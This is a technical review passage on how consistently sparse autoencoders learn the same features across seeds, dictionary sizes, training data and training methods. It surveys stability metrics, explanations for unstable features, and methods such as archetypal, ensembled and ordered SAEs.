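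Song and colleagues' SAEs had half as many features as Paulo and Belrose's, and at most 20 could be active at once, the lowest of the six limits Song's team tried. Paulo and Belrose had found that both a smaller dictionary and fewer active features increase the overlap. The two teams also took activations from different parts of the model. But Song and colleagues trained on only 500 million tokens, which should have lowered agreement.

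For each type of SAE, Song and colleagues reported the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. The value of .82 therefore shows what researchers can achieve if they tune an SAE for consistency. An SAE tuned for accurate reconstruction might score lower.

The two studies disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. In Song's comparison, TopK SAEs were the most stable and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were the least, the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose found on GPT-2. Dead features, which almost never activate, may be part of the reason. Song's ReLU SAEs had many more of them than the TopK SAEs, and dead features in different SAEs are unlikely to point in the same direction, so they lower the average. But the models and settings also differed, and neither study shows that one type is more stable in general.

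Similarity across seeds also varies widely between features, which averages don't show. In Song's TopK SAEs for Pythia, the rarest features, which activated at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine similarity of .51 with their partners, compared with .96 for the most common features. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. Features with a counterpart in every SAE tended to be common, but many unshared features were even more common.

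### When two SAEs should agree

Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect agreement between TopK SAEs. Suppose every activation vector is a combination of k directions from a fixed list, and no two combinations give the same vector. With enough varied examples, only one list can reconstruct every vector perfectly, apart from the order and scale of its entries. Two TopK SAEs that reconstruct the data perfectly would therefore learn the same features.

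Real SAEs fall well short of these conditions. They always leave some reconstruction error, and the theorem calls for an enormous number of examples:

examples = k × (number of ways to choose k features)²

For 20 active features out of 16,384, this is about 10¹³³. Song and colleagues accept that a high PW-MCC on a real language model is only evidence of approximate consistency.

They also tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features. When the SAE had as many entries as true features (16), and the right number could be active at once, TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of .97. ReLU SAEs reached .63.

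Agreement dropped when the SAE was the wrong size. With 160 entries for 80 true features, TopK SAEs still recovered the features well (.95), but agreement between two runs was only .77. Each run had learned several near-copies of the same feature, and the copies differed between runs. With only 80 entries for 800 true features, recovery fell to .74 and agreement to .62. Nobody knows how many true features a language model has, or whether it has a fixed list, so researchers can't choose the right size in advance.

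Song and colleagues want papers on SAE methods to report PW-MCC as standard, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. Consistency can help researchers choose how many features to allow to be active, because it falls if the limit is too high or too low, whereas reconstruction always improves as the limit rises. They also argue that researchers who share SAEs for reuse should know whether the features depend on one training run. Two or three runs are usually enough for a stable score. A team with a small budget might reasonably spend it on longer training instead, but should then list the missing score as a limitation.

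A high PW-MCC does not show that the features are correct, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Two SAEs could make the same mistake, just as a brain measure can be reliable because each person moves their head by a similar amount in every scan.

### Comparing the score with chance

A similarity score also needs a null baseline, which is the score two SAEs would get if they had nothing in common. Random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about .04. But a matching method picks the closest of many candidates, and the closest of 16,384 random directions typically has a cosine of about .15.

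Scores of .7 or .8 on Pythia are therefore far above chance. Chance agreement is much higher in spaces with fewer dimensions. Song's artificial data with 800 true features had only 20 dimensions, where two random lists of 80 directions would agree at roughly .5, so agreement of .62 is not much better than chance.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a 2026 study, compares every stability score with a random baseline of this kind. In some of its SAEs, the reconstruction error, which is the usual measure of whether training has finished, seemed to have stopped falling while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the baseline.

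This happened when the researchers trained SAEs with little computing power on cached activations, a stored set rather than a continuous supply of new ones. Longer training increased the agreement between decoders, so the result does not mean that SAEs in general are no better than random. However, a low reconstruction error can't show that an SAE has trained long enough for its features to be reproducible. With longer training, measures of whether features activated on the same inputs and had the same effects improved more slowly than decoder agreement.

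In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu measured how far agreement between SAEs lags behind reconstruction during training. In a tiny language-model-style network trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving after 20 passes through the data, but the average nearest-neighbour cosine between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It levelled off at .73, compared with about .30 for random directions. On Pythia-410M, SAEs of several sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline after enough training.

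Liu also found that the score can be misleadingly high if it is measured only once, at the wrong point in training. Some training methods restart features that have stopped activating. With these restarts, similarity rose to .89 after ten passes but later fell below that of SAEs trained without them.

### Matched features with different effects

Two features can point in the same direction but activate on different inputs, so researchers can instead match features by the inputs that activate them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) did this with 50,000 images and found that several training methods ranked in the same order as when it matched features by decoder direction. The results for individual pairs of features can still differ between the two ways of matching, even when the rankings are the same.

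Li tested individual pairs of matched features, from SAEs trained with different seeds, on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each pair, Li removed one feature from the model's activations, recorded how the output changed, and then did the same with the other feature. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 pairs per setting.

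| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs with both cosines above .7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% |

No pairs passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches between trained SAEs, so matching identifies real similarities between their features. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosine similarities above .7, but many pairs above that threshold failed, including 208 of 512 in the first setting.

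A simple formula shows why .7 is too lenient for this purpose. Li calculates how much two features differ in what they add to the activations:

difference = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two features' decoder directions, ρ measures how closely their activation strengths match across inputs, and r is the second feature's overall strength relative to the first's. If the features are identical, all three are 1 and the difference is zero. The limit for passing is .25 because the difference is squared.

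Suppose two features activate on exactly the same inputs, so ρ is 1, but their directions have a cosine of .7. If their strengths are equal, the difference is 2 − 1.4 = .6, well over the limit. Even with the most favourable ratio of strengths, the cosine would have to be at least .87 to stay within the limit. The formula gives the difference at the point where the features are removed, not at the model's output, but it predicted the outcome correctly for about 99% of pairs. Li added this test after seeing the main results, and it also worked well on new images and a second sample of features. Researchers who want to replace one SAE's feature with another's can therefore check most pairs without running the rest of the model.

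## Why seeds disagree and whether the unstable features matter

There are three main explanations for why SAEs with different seeds learn different features. Training may stop at different local optima, where no small change improves the solution but better ones exist. Several sets of features may reconstruct the same activations equally well. Or an SAE may use some of its features to fit noise in the data. Researchers can ignore features that only fit noise, but features from one of several valid descriptions still carry information about the model.

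Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on part of a dataset and one trained on all of it converge on the same features as the dataset grows. The two SAEs must have the same objective and enough data for the loss on the sample to reflect the loss on all possible data. Training must approach the lowest possible loss, and only one set of features must be able to achieve that loss. Noise, local optima and equally good sets of features each break one of these conditions.

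### What each explanation predicts

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a local optimum. The activations contain two true features, at right angles, that never occur together. The SAE also has two features, only one of which can be active at a time. In the best solution, each SAE feature matches a different true feature and the error is zero. But suppose the SAE's first feature responds to both true features and its second responds to neither. The error is then lowest when the first feature points halfway between the two true features. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the error further, so training can stop there, leaving the first feature a mixture of the two true features and the second dead. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) describes a simplified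 case in which the number of local optima grows exponentially.

Two SAEs can also disagree when both reconstruct perfectly. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space. It rebuilds the vector (1, 2, 3) with strengths 1, 2 and 3. Another SAE has features along (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3), also at right angles to one another, and rebuilds the same vector with strengths 3, 2 and 1. The cosine between a feature in one SAE and a feature in the other is at most .67, so no features match at the usual threshold of .7, even though both sets cover the same space. Such a set of directions is called a basis, so this explanation is known as basis ambiguity.

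In practice, the two sets are rarely exactly equivalent. The second SAE could not rebuild (1, 0, 0), because that would take a negative strength. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that only reordering and rescaling the features leave an SAE exactly the same, so other choices of basis can at best be nearly equivalent.

The explanations make different predictions about SAEs that differ only in their seed.

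| Cause | Reconstruction error | Space covered by the unstable features | Effect of much more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local optima | May differ between runs | May differ between runs | Instability can remain |
| Basis ambiguity | About equal | The same in every run | Instability remains |
| Noise | About equal | Differs between runs | Instability fades |

### How often each feature comes back

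Gerasimov and colleagues ran the largest test of these ideas. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, using a billion tokens of text per SAE. Every SAE received the same activations in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the proportion of the other 95 SAEs that had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least .7. This proportion estimates how likely the feature is to reappear in a new run.

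The mean probability that a feature would reappear in another SAE was about .75, but few features were near the mean. Stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, made up 52% of the total, and unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5%, made up 10%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size.) If every feature had a 75% chance of reappearing, hardly any would fall in either group. Matching features one to one instead of by nearest neighbour gave nearly the same matches.

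Other models and layers also had both kinds of feature, but the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2-2B to 47% in one set of Pythia-160M SAEs. In GPT-2 it fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10.

### What unstable features respond to

Unstable features activated less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. A language model described one unstable feature as responding to the letters "Tor" at the start of words, and a stable one as responding to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively.

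After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 could classify 100 features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. Stable features were also 4.5 times as likely to have a description that perfectly predicted which new texts would activate them.

### What happens when researchers remove them

To test whether unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of features and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They then put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Because unstable features activate less often, they switched off four of them for every stable one. Based on average frequencies, four unstable features together activate about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature, though stable features more often have very large activations.

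Even so, removing unstable features barely changed the reconstruction and only slightly worsened GPT-2's predictions, while removing far fewer stable features did much more damage. In their ICML abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that researchers can use stability to filter for features that reflect the model.

Another of their experiments suggests that unstable features have some use. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from the most reproducible ones. After brief training, these new SAEs reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary SAE. SAEs built from the least reproducible features did worse than an SAE trained from random weights for the same time. But the training also moved some of the reproducible features towards less reproducible directions, presumably because that improved reconstruction.

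### Unstable features at the top of the ranking

Switching off random groups shows only the average effect of unstable features, so a few of them could still be important. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much GPT-2's predictions worsened when they removed each one. Of the 50 most important features, an average of 47 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed. Four other models showed the same pattern. Across all five models, 50 features chosen at random would include only 19 to 27 without a match.

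They trace this to massive activations, a few extremely large values that language models produce on certain tokens, which draw attention heads to those tokens. In GPT-2, these values put 97% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild a signal of strength 1 in that direction with one feature pointing the same way. It can also use two features of strength 1, one 60 degrees to each side, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK doesn't favor either solution, so each seed covers the direction with its own set of features.

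Removing one feature of the pair leaves nothing to cancel the sideways part of the other. In four models, removing only the sideways part of each top-50 feature caused 88% to 100% of the damage that removing the whole feature did. So the features rank as important largely because of how they fit together within one SAE.

Delisle and Tan then added a small penalty on the sum of the activations. In the example above, the pair has a sum of 2 and the single feature has a sum of 1, so the penalty favours the single feature. In GPT-2, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. This is what we would expect from basis ambiguity, since a small penalty should be enough to decide between two nearly equal solutions.

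Both papers can be right about unstable features. The features that share the dominant direction make up only about 1% of those in use. Across all features, Delisle and Tan found a weak tendency for important ones to be more reproducible. The dominant direction was also probably much weaker in Gerasimov's data. An SAE that reconstructs a direction holding 97% of the variance will explain at least about 97% of it, but Gerasimov's SAEs explained only 89%.

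### Types of SAE and length of training

The type of SAE strongly affects stability. The table shows Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, all with the same dictionary size. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81% |
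| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 50% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60% |

BatchTopK was almost identical to TopK. ReLU SAEs had hardly any unstable features, in line with what Paulo and Belrose found, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Within TopK, allowing more active features improved the reconstruction but made the features less stable. This trade-off is not strict, because JumpReLU with 93 active features explained as much variance as TopK with 80 and had a third as many unstable features.

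Gerasimov's team trained TopK SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. With longer training, the unstable share of features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly.

They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of cosine thresholds, leaving mostly unstable ones. As in earlier tests on random models, a language model could still describe many of these features accurately. The drop suggests that stable features depend on something GPT-2 learned in training. It does not explain why the other features are unstable, because an untrained model may have no sparse structure for the SAEs to find consistently.

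### Unstable features share a subspace

If different seeds produce different bases for the same region, the unstable features of different SAEs should span the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues first estimated how many dimensions the unstable features use. In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 activation dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable features.

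Next they found the main directions of the unstable features in one SAE. These directions captured nearly as much of the unstable features in a second SAE as in the first. A classifier trained on one SAE to identify unstable features by their direction also did almost as well on another, although its F1 score, which combines missed features and false alarms, was only about .7 in either.

The overlap is limited evidence because the subspace is large. On average, any 450 of 768 dimensions contain 59% of a random direction's squared length, so two subspaces of that size overlap a good deal by chance. The overlap is stronger evidence when a few main directions from one SAE account for much of another SAE's features.

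The researchers also built artificial data from 100 known true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane (rank 2). Each data point was the sum of eight features, all with strength 1.

TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly with every seed. The features for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true ones poorly, but the subspaces they spanned were clearly more alike across seeds than random subspaces.

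Some feature directions in a plane can easily add up to another. For example, if three features of equal length point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the sum of the first and last is exactly the middle one, so an SAE cannot distinguish the outer two together from the middle one alone. About half of the data points in the experiment contain at least two of the 20 features in the plane, so this ambiguity would be common.

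*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical rule for when a data point can be built from a list of features in only one way. The rule uses the list's "spark", which is the smallest number of its features that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them cancels to zero. If each data point uses at most m features, the combination is unique whenever the spark is greater than 2m. With eight features per data point, the spark must exceed 16. The spark is 33 for general directions in 32 dimensions, but only 3 in a plane, where any three directions are dependent. The rule becomes harder to satisfy as m rises, which fits the finding that TopK SAEs are less stable when more features can be active.

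The artificial model does not reproduce basis ambiguity perfectly. Two directions count as a match if they are within 46 degrees of each other, so features spread around a plane should nearly always have a match in another run. Only a quarter of the features reappeared, which suggests that many of them pointed partly out of the plane.

The true features were still present in what the SAE missed. Gerasimov's team took data points with exactly one unstable feature active, subtracted everything the stable features explained, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres matched the true features much better than the SAE's own features did. But the team had to know how many true features to look for, and putting the recovered features back into the SAE did not improve its reconstruction.

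Song and colleagues' theorem on when SAEs should agree assumes perfect reconstruction. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) give conditions for approximate agreement when reconstruction is good but imperfect. The data must be plentiful and varied, and features that occur together must point in sufficiently different directions. The 20 features in the plane don't meet the second condition. The paper also proves that, for some lists of features, two encoders that share the same feature directions can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features on the same input.

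### Concepts that form curves

A flat plane is only the simplest case of a concept that needs more than one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts in Llama-3.1-8B that vary continuously or repeat in a cycle. The model's activations for the days of the week form a circle, and those for years form a helix. When the researchers moved the activations gradually along such a shape, such as from one temperature to the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

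An SAE could represent a circle with a small group of features that together span the circle's plane, or it could tile the circle with features that each respond to one stretch of it. The five types of SAE that Bhalla's team trained mixed the two approaches and used many overlapping features. Among the features for years, some responded to a particular final digit and others to the decade.

This means that different seeds can produce very different features. One SAE might have features centred on Monday and Thursday, and another might have features centred between days. Both can cover the whole circle, but a feature-by-feature comparison would find little in common. Bhalla and colleagues argue that researchers should expect such differences and interpret groups of features together.

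They tested part of this by comparing different SAEs. The feature directions agreed only weakly, but when the researchers looked only at activations for one concept, such as the days of the week, the SAEs represented it in very similar ways. These SAEs differed in type and settings, so the result does not isolate the effect of the seed.

If Bhalla's team is right, filtering features by stability would remove those that mean little individually but are part of a description of something the model uses. The masking test might not detect this loss, because it measured average performance on ordinary text, where any one concept is rare.

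### Which explanation fits best

Noise is the weakest of the three as a general explanation. Gerasimov's SAEs were all trained on the same data, so differences between samples cannot have caused the disagreement. Training on ten billion tokens did not remove the unstable features, and features that fit random noise should not repeatedly fall in the same subspace. Some unstable features may still be noise, since they are rare and most have little effect.

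Basis ambiguity is consistent with the shared subspaces and the effect of Delisle and Tan's small penalty. Gerasimov's team also tried a loss that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. This reduced instability but made the reconstruction much worse, as one would expect if unstable features lie where different choices give nearly the same ordinary loss.

Local optima probably contribute as well. Delisle and Tan started one feature in GPT-2's dominant direction and then trained the SAE as usual. The typical number of features sharing that direction fell from 65 to one, and the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 5.5% to 68%. But the unexplained share of the rest of the activations rose from 14.9% to 16.5%. Training can therefore stop at many nearly tied solutions, some better than others, and the seed determines which one it reaches by setting the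 starting weights.

Neither explanation accounts for all of the disagreement. Removing the dominant direction before training made the most important features reproducible, but the share of all features with a match stayed between 44% and 68%. Gerasimov's team say their evidence supports one mechanism but doesn't prove that it produces every unstable feature. They add that exactly which features count as stable depends on their thresholds. Giving every SAE the data in the same order may also have made the features look more stable than they are.

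*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a result that seems to contradict basis ambiguity. If the seed arbitrarily determines which of several similar directions an SAE learns, features with many close neighbours should be the least stable, but in TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M they were the most stable. Matched features also activated on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of .90, while the next-closest candidates did not, which suggests that the matches were not just a result of having many directions nearby. Both results could hold, because having close neighbours is not the same as lying in a low-dimensional subspace, but nobody has yet shown how to reconcile them.

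Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead take the view that language models have a single correct list of features. They prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs learn the most common features first and add rarer ones as the dictionary grows. A rare feature near the limit of an SAE's capacity might then appear with some seeds and not others, which would explain why unstable features are rare. A larger SAE should learn that feature with every seed, though it would have its own borderline features. Gerasimov's results for larger dictionaries are mixed. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

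## Changing the dictionary size or the training method

Retraining an SAE with a new seed changes one arbitrary choice, the starting weights. Researchers also choose how many features the SAE has, what text it trains on and which loss function it uses. Each of these choices affects which features it learns, and some settings make features more stable across seeds.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers increase the dictionary size, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al.) cites an early example involving base64, a way of writing computer data as plain characters. A small SAE had one feature for base64 text. A larger SAE had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

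Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should activate on "short". But if the "short" feature's direction includes the "begins with S" direction, the general feature can stay off, and the reconstruction is just as good with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues, who named this effect in 2024, found an example in a public SAE for Gemma 2. A researcher who reads the general feature's strongest examples would still label it "begins with S" and might never notice that it misses "short".

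Sparsity makes both effects more likely, and they also depend on how many narrow features the dictionary can hold. Two SAEs of different sizes can therefore have features with the same label that activate on different words.

### What a larger dictionary adds

A larger SAE might capture new information or only refine what a smaller one already represents. To distinguish these cases, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304, and developed a method called stitching. They add a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE now includes it twice.

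Testing every combination of features would take too long, so cosine similarity was used as a shortcut. In GPT-2, features with a cosine similarity below .7 to their nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE usually reduced the error, and those above .7 usually increased it. For Gemma-2-2B the best cutoff was .4, so the usual threshold of .7 does not mean the same thing in every model.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about .3. On text that activated this feature, the smaller SAE's error rose by 22%, compared with 13% for the larger SAE. The other 879 features resembled ones in the smaller SAE. Since that SAE has only 768 features, some of the 879 must share a counterpart, as we would expect from feature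 splitting.

Adding all of the larger SAE's new features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error, so new features account for about half of the improvement. The rest comes from replacing groups of old features with their finer versions.

When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a counterpart with a similarity above .7. Only 57% did when the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536, so the seed cannot explain most of this difference.

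### Breaking features into parts

Some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in a smaller one, which splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with coloured shapes. A small SAE could represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which activate for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine features, one for each combination, so that only one activates. The larger SAE is sparser, but its features are less basic because each combines a colour with a shape.

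"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, trained on the decoder directions of a first SAE to look for features that combine simpler ones. The first SAE had 49,152 features and the meta-SAE had 2,304, about four of which were active for each direction. The meta-SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E.

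They then asked GPT-4o-mini to pick a feature from five options using descriptions of the feature's parts. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the idea that large SAEs combine what small ones keep separate.

The breakdown is incomplete, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the parts are also odd, such as a part for Californian cities in the feature for the Android operating system. Even a perfect breakdown would describe the SAE's directions without showing that GPT-2 itself builds "Einstein" out of these parts.

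Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Their small SAEs were incomplete and their large ones contained combinations of simpler features, so no single size met all three conditions. No size was consistently best on practical tasks either. When they used a single feature to detect a property of a text, such as whether a review was positive, the best size depended on the dataset. When they tried to remove one concept without affecting others, larger SAEs tended to do worse, though not consistently.

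They are unsure whether canonical features exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task. Peng and colleagues theorize that a growing dictionary adds ever rarer features from a single correct list. This can explain the new features, but the combined features are harder to reconcile with it.

### Changing the training text

An SAE's training data affects its features too. Working with image models, Fel and colleagues report in *Archetypal SAE* that changing as little as 5% or 10% of the data led to instability similar to that from changing the seed.

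Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M using the Pile or Dolma, two large and varied collections of text. Agreement between two SAEs with different seeds was about .1 to .2 lower if they had also been trained on different collections. Both collections are meant to represent language in general, so a difference between more specialised texts could lower agreement more.

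Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs are unstable partly because their training text is unfamiliar to the language model, so they trained SAEs on text the model itself generated. They prompted the model with only a start-of-text marker and collected about 100 million tokens. They then trained two SAEs with different seeds, matched their features one to one, and counted the features whose match had a cosine similarity of at least .7.

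On Pythia-2.8B, SAEs trained on the model's own text shared 29% of their features. They shared 23% when trained on text written by the smaller Pythia-1.4B, and between 13% and 22% when trained on three sets of instructions and answers, although Pythia had not been trained to follow instructions. These results support the hypothesis, but on Pythia-1.4B, SAEs trained on the model's own text shared 71% of their features, and so did SAEs trained on two of the three instruction sets.

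Ordinary web text is a tougher comparison, and here the model's own text usually did worse.

| Model | The Pile | FineWeb | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 22% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 9% | 9% |

Cho and colleagues think the web text was already varied and familiar enough, while their generated text covered too little of what the models can write. The first tokens of Gemma's generated texts included only 0.4% of its vocabulary.

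The differences between texts are small, and each percentage comes from a single pair of SAEs, so another pair of seeds might change the order. The differences between models are much larger, but they may be due more to training than to the models themselves. The SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B were trained at less than a third of the learning rate used for the GPT-2 SAEs and on only 1.5 times as much text, so they may have been further from fully trained.

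### Building features from real activations

In an ordinary SAE, a feature can point in any direction, including ones that no real activation comes near. The archetypal SAE of Fel and colleagues requires every feature to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres. The dictionary D is then:

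D = WC + Λ

C holds the cluster centres, and each row of W holds the weights for one feature. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, so each feature is a weighted average of the centres. With centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, equal weights give a feature at (.5, .5), but no allowed weights give (1, −1). Λ lets each feature move a short distance from its average, because strict averages give worse reconstructions.

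On DINOv2, an image model, the relaxed version raised the average cosine similarity between one-to-one partners to .93, from .54 for an ordinary TopK SAE. It explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for the TopK SAE. Older methods of finding features were just as stable but explained only 55% to 67%. The relaxed version adds a clustering step and some extra computation during training, which is little for such a large gain in stability.

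However, Li noted that later work traced the gain to the starting weights and the metric, and details in *Archetypal SAE* make this plausible. In the published code, W starts as a table of ones and zeros that assigns each feature to one cluster centre, and Λ starts at zero. Two runs with the same centres therefore start with the same dictionary, even if their seeds differ.

The features in an archetypal SAE also resemble one another more. Judging by the paper's figures, a single shared direction accounts for 17% of the total squared length of the feature directions, compared with 0.7% for TopK. When all the features share a direction this strongly, even a poor match has a fairly high cosine. A comparison with dictionaries made from random averages of the same centres would show how much of the .93 comes from these two sources.

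### Combining several SAEs

If each SAE finds only some of the possible features, researchers can train several and keep them all. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) tried two ways of doing this with eight SAEs. In bagging, the SAEs differ only in their starting weights, and the ensemble averages their reconstructions. In boosting, each SAE trains on the error left by the ones before it, and the ensemble adds the reconstructions.

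They compared both with a single SAE with as many features as the whole ensemble. To measure stability, they ran each method five times, found each feature's most similar counterpart anywhere in the other four runs, and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: stability | Gemma-2-2B: variance explained | Pythia-160M: stability | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
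| One large SAE | .27 | 94.8% | .20 | 98.7% |
| Bagging | .63 | 97.4% | .73 | 92.9% |
| Boosting | .58 | 99.5% | .68 | 99.8% |

A bagged ensemble is eight ordinary SAEs side by side, so bagging does not make any single feature more reproducible. The ensemble's stability can exceed that of one ordinary SAE only because each feature needs just one good match among the 32 SAEs in the other four runs. The low scores in the first row also reflect the instability of large dictionaries, which Paulo and Belrose had already found.

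Boosting changes the features. The later SAEs learn more specific ones because the earlier SAEs already account for the broad patterns. On Pythia-160M, a feature from the first SAE responded to programming terms in general, while one from the last responded to specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java".

Both methods take about eight times as much training as a single SAE. Boosting also has to run its SAEs one after another, both in training and in use. Bagging's other drawback is that its SAEs learn many of the same features. Gadgil and colleagues tested the methods on a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. They trained it on male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender, and then removed the 20 features most related to gender. On a scale where 1 means the classifier does as well as one trained on balanced data, boosting scored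 .07, the large SAE .05 and bagging .02. All three scores are low, but bagging probably did worst because near-copies of the removed features remained. Gerasimov's team had filtered out such near-copies when they pooled features.

### Putting the features in order

Making the order of the features matter can reduce basis ambiguity. Any two perpendicular directions in a plane can together reconstruct every point in it. But if the first direction must also reconstruct the data as well as possible on its own, it has to point along the line where the data vary most, which also determines the second direction.

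Matryoshka SAEs apply this idea to groups of features. A small group must reconstruct the activations as well as it can alone, then a larger group that contains it, and so on. Within a group, the order is still arbitrary. The ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues treats every feature as its own group:

loss = Σ p(ℓ) × (reconstruction error using only the first ℓ features)

Here p(ℓ) is the weight given to each cutoff. Wang and colleagues argue that if the data have only one sparse solution, minimizing the loss recovers the true features in order of how common they are.

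In nine ordered SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 features each, the matched features appeared in a similar order across seeds, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.8. The earliest features were more stable than those of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen groups, but this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features. Over the whole list, the ordered SAEs were less stable. They also took more computing power to train and reconstructed slightly less well.

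The late features do badly because they appear only in the longest versions of the reconstruction, so training rarely adjusts them. In one experiment, two ordered SAEs started from the same weights but were trained on different text, the Pile and Dolma. Their features had an average cosine similarity of .8 and were in almost the same order. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late features had hardly moved from their starting values, in which case much of this agreement existed before training.

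### Penalising large weights

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook add the sum of the squared weights to the loss, a standard technique in machine learning. If a feature improves the reconstruction too little to offset the penalty on its weights, training shrinks it to zero. Because they hold each decoder direction at length one, the penalty in practice affects only the encoder.

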